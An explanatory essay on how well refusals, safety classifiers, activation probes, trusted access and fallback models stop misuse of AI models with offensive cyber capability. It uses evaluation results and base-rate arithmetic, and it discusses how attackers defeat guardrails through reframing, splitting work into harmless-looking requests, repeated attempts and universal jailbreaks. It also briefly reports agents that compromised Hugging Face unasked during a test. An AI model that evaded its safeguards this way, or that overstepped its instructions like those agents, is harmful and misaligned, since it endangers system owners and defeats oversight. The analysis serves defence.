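# Can refusals and guardrails reliably stop misuse of AI models with offensive cyber capability?

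## What the guardrails are meant to prevent

Guardrails are the measures an AI developer takes to keep its model from helping with harmful tasks. For models with offensive cyber capability, the harmful task is breaking into other people's computers. The large language models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude have become good at finding flaws in software and writing code that exploits them. The companies that sell these models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, want to offer that skill to security staff and deny it to criminals and hostile states, but it is an open question whether they can do so reliably.

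### The vocabulary of an attack

A vulnerability is a mistake in software, or in how someone has set it up, that lets an outsider make the system do what its owner never intended. An exploit is the code or sequence of steps that uses the mistake to gain access or cause damage, and a patch is the correction. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the company's closed programme for defenders, describes an example. Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had kept from the public, found a vulnerability in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. The model then built an exploit that an attacker could use to forge certificates and put up a fake bank website that looked perfectly genuine. The vulnerability has now been patched.

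If maintainers are the first to learn of a flaw in their software, they write a patch and users install it, but if attackers find it first, they have a zero-day, a flaw that the maintainers don't yet know about. Even after maintainers learn of a flaw, attackers can exploit it until users install the patch. Anthropic reports that severe bugs found by Mythos Preview took two weeks on average to patch, and users then still had to install the update. Searching for flaws is called dual use because the work is the same whoever does it.

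A penetration test is a break-in ordered by a network's owner to find the network's weak points. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop, choosing each action after seeing the result of the last. ARTEX is an open-source framework that uses AI agents for penetration tests. It has no model of its own but connects to outside ones, including Claude, GPT and DeepSeek, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*. On 13 November 2026 the FBI warned that attackers had been using ARTEX since at least August. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* reports that some intrusions went from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours, and that one campaign against South Korean financial institutions took the personal information of about 67,000 people. A hired tester and a thief who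 both run ARTEX may well send the model behind it much the same text.

### The kinds of guardrail

Developers combine several kinds of guardrail. OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) that it could not rely on any single one.

A refusal comes from the model itself, which is trained to decline certain requests. A safety classifier is a smaller automated system that checks the model's inputs and outputs and blocks whatever it flags as dangerous. The developer may then send the blocked request to a less capable model, called a fallback. Monitoring is slower. Software and human reviewers look through activity for signs of abuse, and the company can act against the account. Access rules determine who gets which version of a model. Under trusted access, users vetted by the developer get a model with fewer restrictions, as in Anthropic's Cyber Verification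 Program and OpenAI's Daybreak. The most restrictive measure is to withhold the model entirely.

Nearly all of these guardrails depend on the developer running the model on its own computers. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it without a classifier or monitoring. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, note that hackers like such models because they can run them locally and change their settings.

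### Misuse, and models that exceed their instructions

Guardrails in this sense are meant to stop people who want to do harm. A capable model can also cause a break-in unasked. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) treats the two as separate pathways with separate safeguards. Its example of the unasked kind is an incident in summer 2026, when OpenAI agents taking an exploit-writing test compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, so there was no malicious request for a refusal or a classifier to catch.

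The guardrails discussed here are meant to prevent misuse by users, though some are also meant to keep a model within its instructions. Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, reports that OpenAI had its production safeguards switched off during that test and believes, from later testing, that they would have prevented the incident. But evidence that a model stays within its instructions is of little use for predicting what happens when the instructions are criminal.

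### Why the question became urgent in 2026

Capture-the-flag exercises are an older measure of cyber skill. A tester hides a piece of text, the flag, in a system with a weakness, and the model has to exploit the weakness to retrieve it. OpenAI reported that its models' score on these exercises rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% that November. However, the exercises mostly test one skill at a time, while a real intrusion involves dozens of connected steps.

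The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network in which an attacker needs 32 steps to get from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that this would take a human about 20 hours. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and withheld it from general release. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and became the first model to solve a second simulation, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI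 tests*.

The Last Ones was an easy target, with no active defenders or defensive tooling, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks to which someone had already given it access.

That was already enough to worry its maker. On 22 May Anthropic explained why it was still holding models of this class back: no company, itself included, "has developed safeguards strong enough to prevent such models from being misused". A vendor that says this is arguing against selling its own product, which is some reason to believe it. (A cynic could answer that it is also good advertising for the product.)

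OpenAI reached a different verdict on its own model a little over three months later. On 1 September it named GPT-6 Astra the first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities. A model reaches that level if it can find zero-days of every severity and write working exploits for them, without human help, in many critical systems that are hardened, or set up to withstand attack. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. As evidence, OpenAI described how Astra chained previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser so that just opening a file let it run commands on the underlying computer.

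The company nevertheless judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. Does that mean someone had solved the problem Anthropic described in May? Only in part, because OpenAI did not hand the full capability to everyone. Astra's most advanced cyber functions went at first to a small group of testers. The same caution continued in the autumn. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, reports that GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model of 5 November, was open initially to a small number of approved customers, and Ding and Anderson found Mythos Preview still out of general release in the middle of that month. (Anthropic did release another model, Claude Fable 5, behind guardrails of its own.)

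Astra's strength against well-protected systems is less settled than the word "Critical" suggests. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, found that offensive use could pose meaningful risk to real systems, but it reports no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. "Hardened" can describe many levels of protection, and the two findings may concern different levels.

The newest result, from 1 December 2026, removes some of the reassurance that April's target had been weakly defended. AISI had spent five months building a harder network called Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*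 gives the totals as 12 out of 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the network, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists important caveats to the test. No security team was watching the network. A Windows protection for stored credentials was off for technical reasons. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defence agency, warned against reading the test as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. But he thought it possible,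 and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

AISI also disabled the models' cyber safeguards before testing them, so the result measures the capabilities the guardrails have to block, but not whether they block them.

So far, attacks outside the laboratory look more ordinary. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said in an alert of 30 November that tools like ARTEX give attackers speed and scale but change neither their techniques nor the vulnerabilities they target (Zurier 2026, *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*). The NCSC, which has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, similarly says that they exploit old weaknesses, but faster, more persistently and more cheaply (IBTimes UK, *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*). Attacks on old weaknesses can still do a great deal of damage.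 The NCSC counted 80 nationally significant attacks in the year to the end of August, before most of this rise (ITPro, *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*).

Guardrails are meant to prevent two kinds of misuse. In the first, which is rare and spectacular, a model invents new ways into well-protected systems for someone who could never have done it alone. In the second, a model carries out routine break-ins cheaply. In either case, "uplift" means whatever the model lets an attacker do beyond what other available tools already allow.

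### What "reliable" has to mean

A guardrail that turns away one clumsy request hasn't shown much. To be reliable at scale, a set of guardrails has to pass three tests at once:

- *Resistance*: it holds against attackers who keep trying, with time, money and software to generate new attempts.
- *Usefulness*: defenders can still get their work done with the model.
- *Lasting value*: it still reduces harm once attackers can get equal capability from another model.

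A guardrail that blocks nearly every request can still fail against someone who keeps trying, because small failure rates add up. Suppose it stops 99 of every 100 attempts to obtain a forbidden exploit. If the attempts were independent, someone who made 100 of them would get through at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts aren't independent. The attacker learns from each failure, which raises the odds of success, and the developer may notice the pattern and close the account, which lowers them.

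Usefulness has its own arithmetic. Imagine that one cyber request in a thousand comes from an attacker, and that a classifier wrongly blocks 1% of the honest ones. It then blocks about ten legitimate requests for every malicious one it had any chance of catching. (Both numbers are invented. The point is that when honest users vastly outnumber attackers, even a low rate of false positives, meaning blocked legitimate requests, falls mostly on the people the model was supposed to help.)

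Tightening a guardrail enough to resist misuse therefore tends to make the model less useful. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that no system can guarantee it will prevent all cyber misuse without severely hurting defensive work. When it announced Astra's safeguards nine months later, it expected them to create more friction than it ultimately intended and warned that they might interrupt even tasks with no obvious link to security.

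Trusted access lets a developer give vetted defenders more freedom while keeping strict limits on other users. Generous access can also lose some resistance to misuse, because it makes a vetted account worth stealing. Amazon's threat researchers set up decoy systems in October and recorded AI agents hunting for credentials to commercial AI models. They linked the agents to ARTEX with moderate confidence. IBTimes UK reports that the attackers used stolen keys to pay for further searches.

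How long a guardrail remains useful depends on how quickly other models catch up, which no single developer controls. AISI found in July 2026 that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, a narrower gap than the 6 to 10 months it had measured through most of 2025. The NCSC's Haigh expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027, according to Help Net Security. On that schedule, even a perfect guardrail on one company's model can delay attackers by only some months. The delay is worthwhile if defenders use it to find and patch flaws with the stronger model. If the guardrail is so strict that they can't, the software will be no better defended when attackers target it a few months later.

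## Why it is hard to decide which cyber requests to refuse

A developer can base a refusal policy only on the information available to a model or classifier, which is often not enough to tell an attacker from a defender. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who types "find vulnerabilities in my code". The user may want to patch the code, or may be falsely claiming another company's code as their own and looking for a way to break in.

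### What the model cannot check

Whether a model should refuse a cyber request usually depends on who owns the target and whether the owner agreed to the work. Penetration testers have that agreement in a contract, which may cover only some of a client's machines. But a login page doesn't show a model who owns the system or whether a contract covers it.

*A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an attacker who claimed to be a security engineer at Wikipedia and asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to test the login on a staging site, where engineers try out changes before release. Claude Code declined because it could verify neither the person's job nor Wikipedia's permission. The refusal was right because the person was an attacker, but a real Wikipedia engineer who sent the same message would presumably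 have been refused too. Asking for paperwork wouldn't help much, since anyone can forge a document, as Jones and colleagues point out.

What users say about their purpose is also weak evidence. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes two requests for identical actions that differed only in their opening lines. Three leading models refused one and complied with the other. Honest explanations can even backfire. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) found in tests that models refused defenders more often when the defenders said they were authorised.

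If a user states a malicious purpose, that is a good reason to refuse, because few people announce a crime they don't intend. But a good stated purpose doesn't help distinguish honest users from careful criminals, since both would give one.

Checking users' identities helps, but it doesn't show whether a user has permission to test a particular system. OpenAI forbids users of Daybreak, its programme for vetted defenders, from doing dual-use work "without proper authorization, or in excess of granted authorization". Approval for Daybreak doesn't grant that permission, and OpenAI leaves users responsible for staying within the agreed scope. A vetted tester who strays onto a machine outside the contract may send the model much the same commands as one who stays within it.

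Even if a model knew the user's intentions, the choice between refusing and complying would still be crude. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that a yes-or-no boundary suits cybersecurity especially badly, because a general answer may be safe where a detailed, ready-to-use answer to the same question would help an attacker. They propose training that focuses on the safety of the output. A model trained this way could explain a type of flaw to anyone, but a defender who has to reproduce the flaw to fix it also needs the details.

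### Three ways to draw the line

If intent and authorisation are out of reach, the policy has to rest on something else. Linder and colleagues, most of them at the evaluation company Irregular, chose the technical content of the request. Security practitioners wrote a collection of requests, from harmless to plainly malicious, and labelled them while ignoring any purpose that the text stated. They then searched for pairs with identical labels that seemed to deserve different answers, and revised the labels to separate them. This left five dimensions:

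- *Offensive Action Contribution*: how much of the work of an attack the model would do by complying, from almost none to nearly all.
- *Offensive Risk*: how much harm to expect if the user does mean to attack. Tightening a company's access permissions rates as negligible, while tampering with a hospital's backup power could cost lives.
- *Technical Complexity*: how much expertise the answer demonstrates, from a layperson's to that of a specialist with ten or more years of experience.
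- *Defensive Benefit*: how far the answer could improve the user's security. A search of network traffic for signs of intrusion rates as significant.
- *Expected Frequency for Legitimate Users*: how often honest users make such a request. Antivirus scans are extremely common. Requests to encrypt the system files of a remote computer almost never have a legitimate use.

Technical Complexity is a reason both to refuse a request and to help with it. The harder the task, the more the model adds to what an unskilled attacker or defender could do alone.

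Standard catalogues of attack techniques give the same classification to two requests about making a program start automatically, one for a Windows computer and one for a Cisco network device. Linder and colleagues improve on this by rating the two differently. They rate the Windows request as quite common among legitimate users, low in risk and within the abilities of a relative beginner. They rate the Cisco request as uncommon, requiring an expert and medium in risk, partly because such devices have weaker means of detecting abuse. A developer could reasonably allow the Windows request and refuse the Cisco one.

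An organisation still has to choose a rule for turning ratings into decisions. The strictest of the paper's three sample policies allows a request only if its Offensive Risk is low and its Defensive Benefit is at least moderate. Linder and colleagues say this would block many useful requests. The other two policies use all five dimensions. Linder and colleagues recommend none of the three because organisations differ in how much risk they will tolerate.

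The labels are also not fully reliable. Experienced annotators disagreed about how much expertise one task required, and the paper calls judgements of legitimate frequency "highly subjective". It also provides no automatic way to produce the ratings, which a developer handling millions of requests would need.

Jones and colleagues, at the security company Gray Swan AI and Carnegie Mellon University, propose that agents decide what to refuse based on the target. Under their framework, agents should refuse all offensive work against red targets, which belong to government, healthcare, the power grid or transport, because an attack there could cause immediate physical harm or large-scale disruption. Agents may always attack green targets, which are obvious exercises such as capture-the-flag servers. All other targets are yellow, and the decision depends on context. The agent should inspect the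 target before deciding, because otherwise it may refuse to help a tester attack a private copy of a well-known website on his own computer. In the researchers' tests, simple reframing of a request often got past the models' refusals.

Inspecting a target can tell a model more about it, but not whether the owner agreed. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that most security work currently falls into the yellow category, so their scheme settles the extreme cases but leaves most decisions open. Developers would also find it hard to apply the red rule without exceptions, because hospitals and power companies need penetration tests at least as much as anyone else. Anthropic took a different approach in October 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), a small group of verified organisations may test systems such as power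 grids and government networks with the fewest blocks, after a review that includes the US government.

For the general public, Anthropic sorts requests by what they offer attackers compared with defenders. It published four categories for the classifiers of Claude Fable 5, the guarded model it had released in June 2026:

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, theft of data | Block everything |
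| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but still block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow |

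Defenders regularly practise some of the techniques in the prohibited category, such as evading detection, but Anthropic blocks requests for them because attackers stand to gain far more. In the high-risk category, Anthropic says that legitimate work differs from harmful work in who is doing it and under what authorisation. A classifier can't determine either, so the company blocks both penetration testers and attackers. Even in the low-risk category, it blocks many requests it considers probably harmless, to reduce the risk of missing dangerous ones.

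### One codebase under all three schemes

Finding flaws in a given codebase is a good test of these schemes because it is ordinary work for defenders and an obvious first step for attackers. Linder and colleagues use this request to explain their first dimension. Checking a private codebase for syntax errors contributes nothing to an attack. Checking it for the OWASP Top 10, a well-known list of security risks in web applications, contributes minimally, because the attacker would still have to work out how to exploit any flaws found. If the user also asks for an exploit, the contribution becomes meaningful. If the user then asks the model to find systems to attack and use the exploit on them, the rating rises to full or near-full automation.

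The paper rates searching for flaws and fixing them as quite common among legitimate users. A policy built on the framework would therefore probably allow the search alone and start refusing requests further up the scale, at a point that depends on how cautious the developer is.

The scheme of Jones and colleagues covers attacks on websites, so it doesn't apply directly to source code. Code from a training exercise would be green, and a hospital's patient-record software presumably red. An ordinary company's code would be yellow, which doesn't settle whether the agent should refuse. Shared code is even harder to classify. The cryptography library wolfSSL, for example, surely runs on some devices in hospitals, so a search of it could count as yellow because it is a general-purpose library, or red because hospitals use it. Sorting by sector works better for running systems, which have one owner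 and one purpose.

Under Anthropic's categories, a request to find flaws in a codebase is low-risk if other models could also find them and high-risk if only Fable 5 could. But nobody knows which kind of flaw a codebase contains until someone has looked, so a classifier that reads only the request cannot determine the category. A classifier that reads the model's output has more information, but to apply the rule it would still have to estimate whether another company's model could have found the same flaw.

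That estimate also goes out of date. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a vulnerability that became public in December 2021. An attacker would have gained a great deal from a model that found it before anyone else, but gains nothing from one that finds it now, because every scanner detects it.

All three approaches allow at least some plain searches for vulnerabilities, and so do the developers in practice. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic told customers in October that its general models could still find vulnerabilities in "owned source code", and OpenAI lists secure code review among the standard uses of its models. The word "owned" brings back the original problem, because the classifier receives the source code but no proof of who owns it.

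A developer could partly avoid that problem by allowing anyone to find flaws and restricting only exploits. Linder and colleagues' scale and Anthropic's categories both rank exploit writing as more serious, and an attacker who has to write the exploit himself faces extra work. But the two can't be cleanly separated, because, as Anthropic concedes, attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a public vulnerability report or by studying a patch. Anthropic argues for allowing the search anyway, on the grounds that defenders gain more from knowing what to fix than attackers gain from the same report. Security professionals have long held this view, but it assumes that someone fixes the flaw, and when a criminal searches privately, the maintainer never receives a report.

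### Why most blocks can be mistakes

Suppose a developer has decided which requests to refuse and built a good filter to enforce that decision. In this invented example, 0.1% of 1,000,000 requests are malicious, and the filter blocks 99% of the malicious requests and 5% of the legitimate ones.

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Legitimate | 49,950 | 949,050 | 999,000 |
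| Total | 50,940 | 949,060 | 1,000,000 |

The filter misses only 10 malicious requests, but it also blocks 49,950 legitimate ones, so about 98% of its blocks are errors. Catching those 10 as well would barely change that percentage, which depends much more on the false-positive rate. For half of the blocks to be correct, the filter could wrongly block only about 0.1% of legitimate requests, rather than the 5% assumed here.

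This is the base-rate problem, named for the low underlying frequency of what one is looking for. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applied it to software that raises an alarm at signs of a break-in. Its example is a small computer installation that logs a million records a day, about 20 of them from intrusions. Even if the detector caught every intrusion and raised a false alarm on only 1 in 100,000 harmless records, about a third of its alarms would be false. At 1 in 1,000, about 98% would be false. Based on studies of operators in power stations and factories, Axelsson expected staff to start ignoring the alarms long before false ones became that common.

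The base rate also explains why a filter can look excellent in testing. On a test set with equal numbers of malicious and legitimate requests, about 95% of the imaginary filter's blocks would be correct, compared with 2% in the million requests above. *SITO* (2026), a study of a commercial text-safety filter, cautions that balanced test sets overstate precision in deployment, so it calculates precision for assumed shares of harmful text of 1%, 5% and 10%. If 10% of requests were malicious, about 69% of the imaginary filter's blocks would be correct. A developer who doesn't know how many of its users are attackers can't tell which of these figures applies.

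If 98% of blocks are mistakes, the harm depends on what follows a block. Axelsson's alarms are only partly comparable, because a person has to investigate an alarm, while a filter can block a request without anyone's attention. If the user can get a decent answer from a fallback model, a wrong block may delay them by a few minutes. But a signal that is wrong 98% of the time is nearly useless as grounds for closing someone's account.

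An average false-positive rate of 5% can also hide who suffers the errors. If one legitimate request in twenty concerned security, a filter could reach that average by blocking all of those requests and no other legitimate ones. The model would then be worthless to defenders, though most customers would never notice the filter. Real filters lean in this direction. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the safeguards on its general models block most cyber work. Security staff therefore need to know the false-positive rate on their own requests.

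### Repeated attempts and long attacks

The base-rate calculation treats each request as a separate event, but attackers try again. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has even odds of getting through at least once in 69 attempts and about a 63% chance in 100. To keep the chance below 5% over 100 attempts, the developer would have to cut the failure rate per attempt to about 1 in 2,000.

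Long attacks appear easier for the developer to catch, because each step is another chance to detect them. For example, an attack on the simulated corporate network that AISI built takes about 30 steps. If monitoring misses each step 90% of the time, and the steps are independent, the whole attack goes unnoticed with probability 0.9³⁰, or about 4%.

The 4% figure holds only if the first detection ends the attack, for instance because the developer closes the account. If the filter merely blocks the request and the attacker can retry each step once, each step gets through 99% of the time and the complete attack succeeds about 74% of the time.

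Closing accounts at the first warning would lock out honest users too. If each request has an independent 5% chance of being wrongly flagged, an honest user who sends 30 requests has about a 79% chance of being flagged at least once. The developer therefore has to look for patterns across many requests, which is harder than judging them one at a time.

An attacker can also split the work into small requests that each look harmless. Linder and colleagues concede that their ratings, like any method that judges requests in isolation, can miss this. They cite GTG-1002, an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, as a case where individually unremarkable requests could add up to a serious attack. If each step then goes unnoticed 99% of the time, a 30-step attack gets through about 74% of the time without any retries.

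Developers have started to sell tools that detect misuse spread over many requests. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that one such system entered public beta on 24 November, for customers who don't let Anthropic retain their conversations. Connecting the requests requires a record of them, which the customer keeps in its own cloud.

All of these calculations assume that attempts are independent, but real attempts are not. Attackers and developers learn from each one, and a filter that blocks one prompt will probably block others that are nearly identical. A success rate of 1% per attempt can therefore describe very different situations. If every attacker has an independent 1% chance on each attempt, 63% of them succeed within 100 attempts. If 1% of attackers have a method that always works and the rest have none, only 1% ever succeed.

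Refusals at different steps of an attack are most closely connected when the attacker has a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes a universal jailbreak, which unblocks an entire class of harmful behaviours, from a narrow one, which unblocks one specific harmful behaviour. Someone with a narrow jailbreak may get through one step of an attack and get stuck at the next. A universal jailbreak can work at every step, so a 30-step attack no longer gives the developer 30 separate chances to stop it.

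Suppose that, in the same 30-step attack, 90% of attackers have a universal jailbreak that hides every step, while monitoring catches the other 10% at once. Each step still escapes notice 90% of the time on average, but now 90% of attacks escape entirely, compared with 4% when we assumed the steps were independent. This is an extreme case, chosen to show how little we can infer from the average. An attacker who needed hundreds of attempts to find such a jailbreak can also reuse it and share it with others who made no attempts themselves. The developer has one advantage, which is that if it discovers the method and manages to block it, it blocks it for all of them.

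## How the guardrails of current models are built

No single filter can reliably tell attackers from defenders, so developers run several in sequence, hoping that each will catch some of the attackers the others miss. Security engineers call this defence in depth. Anthropic says that no single safety mechanism on Claude Fable 5 is a perfect defence, but that together they make the model very difficult to misuse. Combining defences helps much less if the same trick defeats all of them.

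Fable 5 is a good model to study because Anthropic offers it in two forms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks published with it on 9 June, explains that Fable 5 has the same parameters as Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic gave vetted partners Mythos 5 with the cyber safeguards lifted and released Fable 5 to the public with the safeguards on. Any difference in what the two will do for an attacker must therefore come from the guardrails around the model.

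For example, a Fable 5 user might paste in the details of a browser crash and ask for a working exploit.

### The model's own refusal

The model itself is the first thing that could stop this user. Refusal training changes the model's parameters, so Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share its effects.

In this case the training probably wouldn't help. In a test described below, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 browser crashes and asked for exploits, and the model produced a working one nearly nine times out of ten. The flaws already had patches, and the model might well refuse a user who mentioned a victim. But the result suggests that Anthropic hasn't trained the model to refuse exploit writing in general, presumably because some partners who use Mythos 5 for defence need it to write exploits.

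Trained refusal is also weak against people who set out to defeat it. Anthropic reported that jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against a model without classifiers, and 4.4% of the time after it added first-generation classifiers.

Training can help when an attacker splits a project into harmless-looking pieces. Anthropic's reviewers found that Mythos 5 considers the whole conversation. In one test, a simulated user asked for the parts of an online influence campaign one at a time, and the model declined the later parts because of what the earlier ones added up to. It can't consider requests from conversations it has no record of.

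### Probes and classifiers

The main barrier to the exploit request is therefore a pair of automated filters. While a model reads and writes text, it computes many intermediate numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that looks for patterns in them. Anthropic uses one to screen all of Fable 5's traffic for suspicious cyber work. This adds little computation because the model already computes the activations.

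When the probe flags an exchange, a second classifier checks it. This classifier is a separate language model trained for the job, and its result is combined with the probe's to determine whether to block the conversation. If the probe flagged 5% of traffic (an invented figure), Anthropic would have to run the second classifier, which takes more compute, on only one exchange in twenty. The second classifier can't catch an attack that the probe misses, so it makes sense to let the probe flag too much and have the second classifier correct the false alarms.

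Anthropic modelled this system on its earlier "constitutional classifiers", which check both what users send and what the model writes, and which were trained on synthetic examples generated from written rules about what to allow. To train the cyber classifiers, it collected harmful exchanges, altered them to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most, and repeatedly added new attacks devised by its own automated testers. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model works as an agent, because it thinks widespread abuse would depend on them.

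A probe works only with the model whose activations it was trained on, so every new model needs its own. When Anthropic wanted outside testers to attack similar safeguards on the older Claude Opus 4.8, it could reuse the second classifier but had to train a new probe. Tests of one model's safeguards provide only partial evidence about the next model's, and Anthropic warned that these results might not carry over exactly to Fable 5.

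The filters may also need time to recognise an attack. The ExploitBench benchmark tests whether a model can build an exploit for a known flaw in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after an average of 27 turns, out of a maximum of 300. The model may have done some useful work by then. The attempts were also undisguised, and an attacker who concealed the purpose might take longer to detect.

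### Where to set the threshold

A classifier typically scores each exchange by how dangerous it looks, and the developer chooses the score above which the system blocks it. The invented figures below show the effect of lowering that threshold for a classifier that receives 100 attacks and 10,000 legitimate security requests.

| Block if the score is above | Attacks blocked | Attacks missed | Legitimate requests blocked |
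|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 95 | 5 | 1,000 |
| 0.2 | 99 | 1 | 4,000 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 stops 15 more attacks but wrongly blocks 900 more legitimate requests, or 60 for each extra attack stopped. Lowering it further to 0.2 wrongly blocks 750 more legitimate requests for each extra attack stopped, because the remaining attacks look so much like ordinary work that the classifier can catch them only by blocking a great deal of it.

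Anthropic deliberately accepts many of these false positives. Its classifiers let a request through only if it looks very clearly safe, and it calls the range of probably harmless requests that they block the safety margin. For Fable 5, it made this margin much larger than in any earlier launch. The company expected this to frustrate users, but wanted to make the model's other abilities widely available without waiting for a more accurate classifier. According to the system card, Anthropic also put coverage first to launch sooner and planned to improve precision (the share of blocks that are correct) afterwards.

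The margin also acts as a buffer against jailbreaks. If a user phrases requests in a way that gets slightly past the classifier, the requests that become available are mostly ones Anthropic considered harmless. Without the margin, the same small jailbreak would give access to dangerous material. The margin doesn't help against a universal jailbreak, which unlocks the dangerous requests as well.

A developer can also retrain the classifier, which can reduce both kinds of error at once but doesn't always. In June, Anthropic trained a classifier to stop one reported way around Fable 5's safeguards. The new classifier blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

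### What happens to a blocked request

If the classifiers flag the request for a browser exploit, the response depends on how the user reached the model. In Anthropic's web, desktop and mobile apps, Opus 4.8 automatically answers instead, and the app shows which model handled the request. Programmers who connect their own software to Fable 5 get a block by default, with a code for the type of refusal, but they can choose to have another model answer.

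The fallback makes the large safety margin more tolerable, because a programmer whose harmless question trips the classifier still gets an answer from a capable model and loses only some quality and perhaps a little time. The accompanying notice is fair to honest users, but attackers also learn from it that the classifier caught them.

Opus 4.8 has its own cyber safeguards, which automatically block requests that suggest prohibited or high-risk use, according to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*. A request for ransomware could therefore fail on Fable 5 and again on Opus 4.8, and so could a penetration tester's legitimate request for the browser exploit. Anthropic advised such testers to apply for verified access to Opus 4.8.

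### What the fallback withholds

The fallback improves security only to the extent that the fallback model is less skilled than the model it replaces. Anthropic measured this difference with safeguards off and found the widest gap in a test on version 147 of Mozilla's Firefox browser.

The test starts with 50 categories of crash that an earlier Claude model had found. The model under test gets the crashes and a copy of Firefox's JavaScript engine in an isolated environment. It has to work out which crashes corrupt memory in a usable way, choose one, and build an exploit that copies a secret file to another folder. JavaScript alone can't do that, so success means the model has run code of its own choosing. Anthropic ran five trials for each category, 250 in all. Mythos 5 produced a full working exploit in 221 trials (88.4%), compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8, which often gained partial control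 of the processor but rarely turned that into a finished exploit.

The 88.4% doesn't mean that Mythos 5 can break into Firefox nine times out of ten. Anthropic supplied the crashes, so the test didn't measure whether the model could find them. Firefox 148 had already fixed the flaws. The test also left out the browser's sandbox, which keeps a compromised web page away from the rest of the computer. A real attacker would usually need another exploit to get through it. The figure also doesn't mean that 88.4% of the crashes were exploitable, because the model could look through the available crashes and pick a promising one.

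Other tests in the same system card give a less dramatic picture:

| Test | What the model had to do | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 147 | Build a working exploit from supplied crashes | 88.4% | 8.8% |
| ExploitBench | Complete 16 stages of exploiting known V8 flaws (average share completed) | 78% | 40% |
| OSS-Fuzz, serious result | Find a flaw in open-source software and use it to write to memory, or better | 32.4% | 18.2% |
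| OSS-Fuzz, any result | Find a flaw that at least crashes the software | 80.0% | 61.5% |
| CyberGym | Reproduce a known flaw from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% |

An attacker who gets the fallback model, Opus 4.8, loses a great deal of skill at building exploits and much less at finding flaws. CyberGym may understate the difference between the models, since Anthropic later dropped it for being too easy to separate strong models, but the attacker still loses the most in building exploits.

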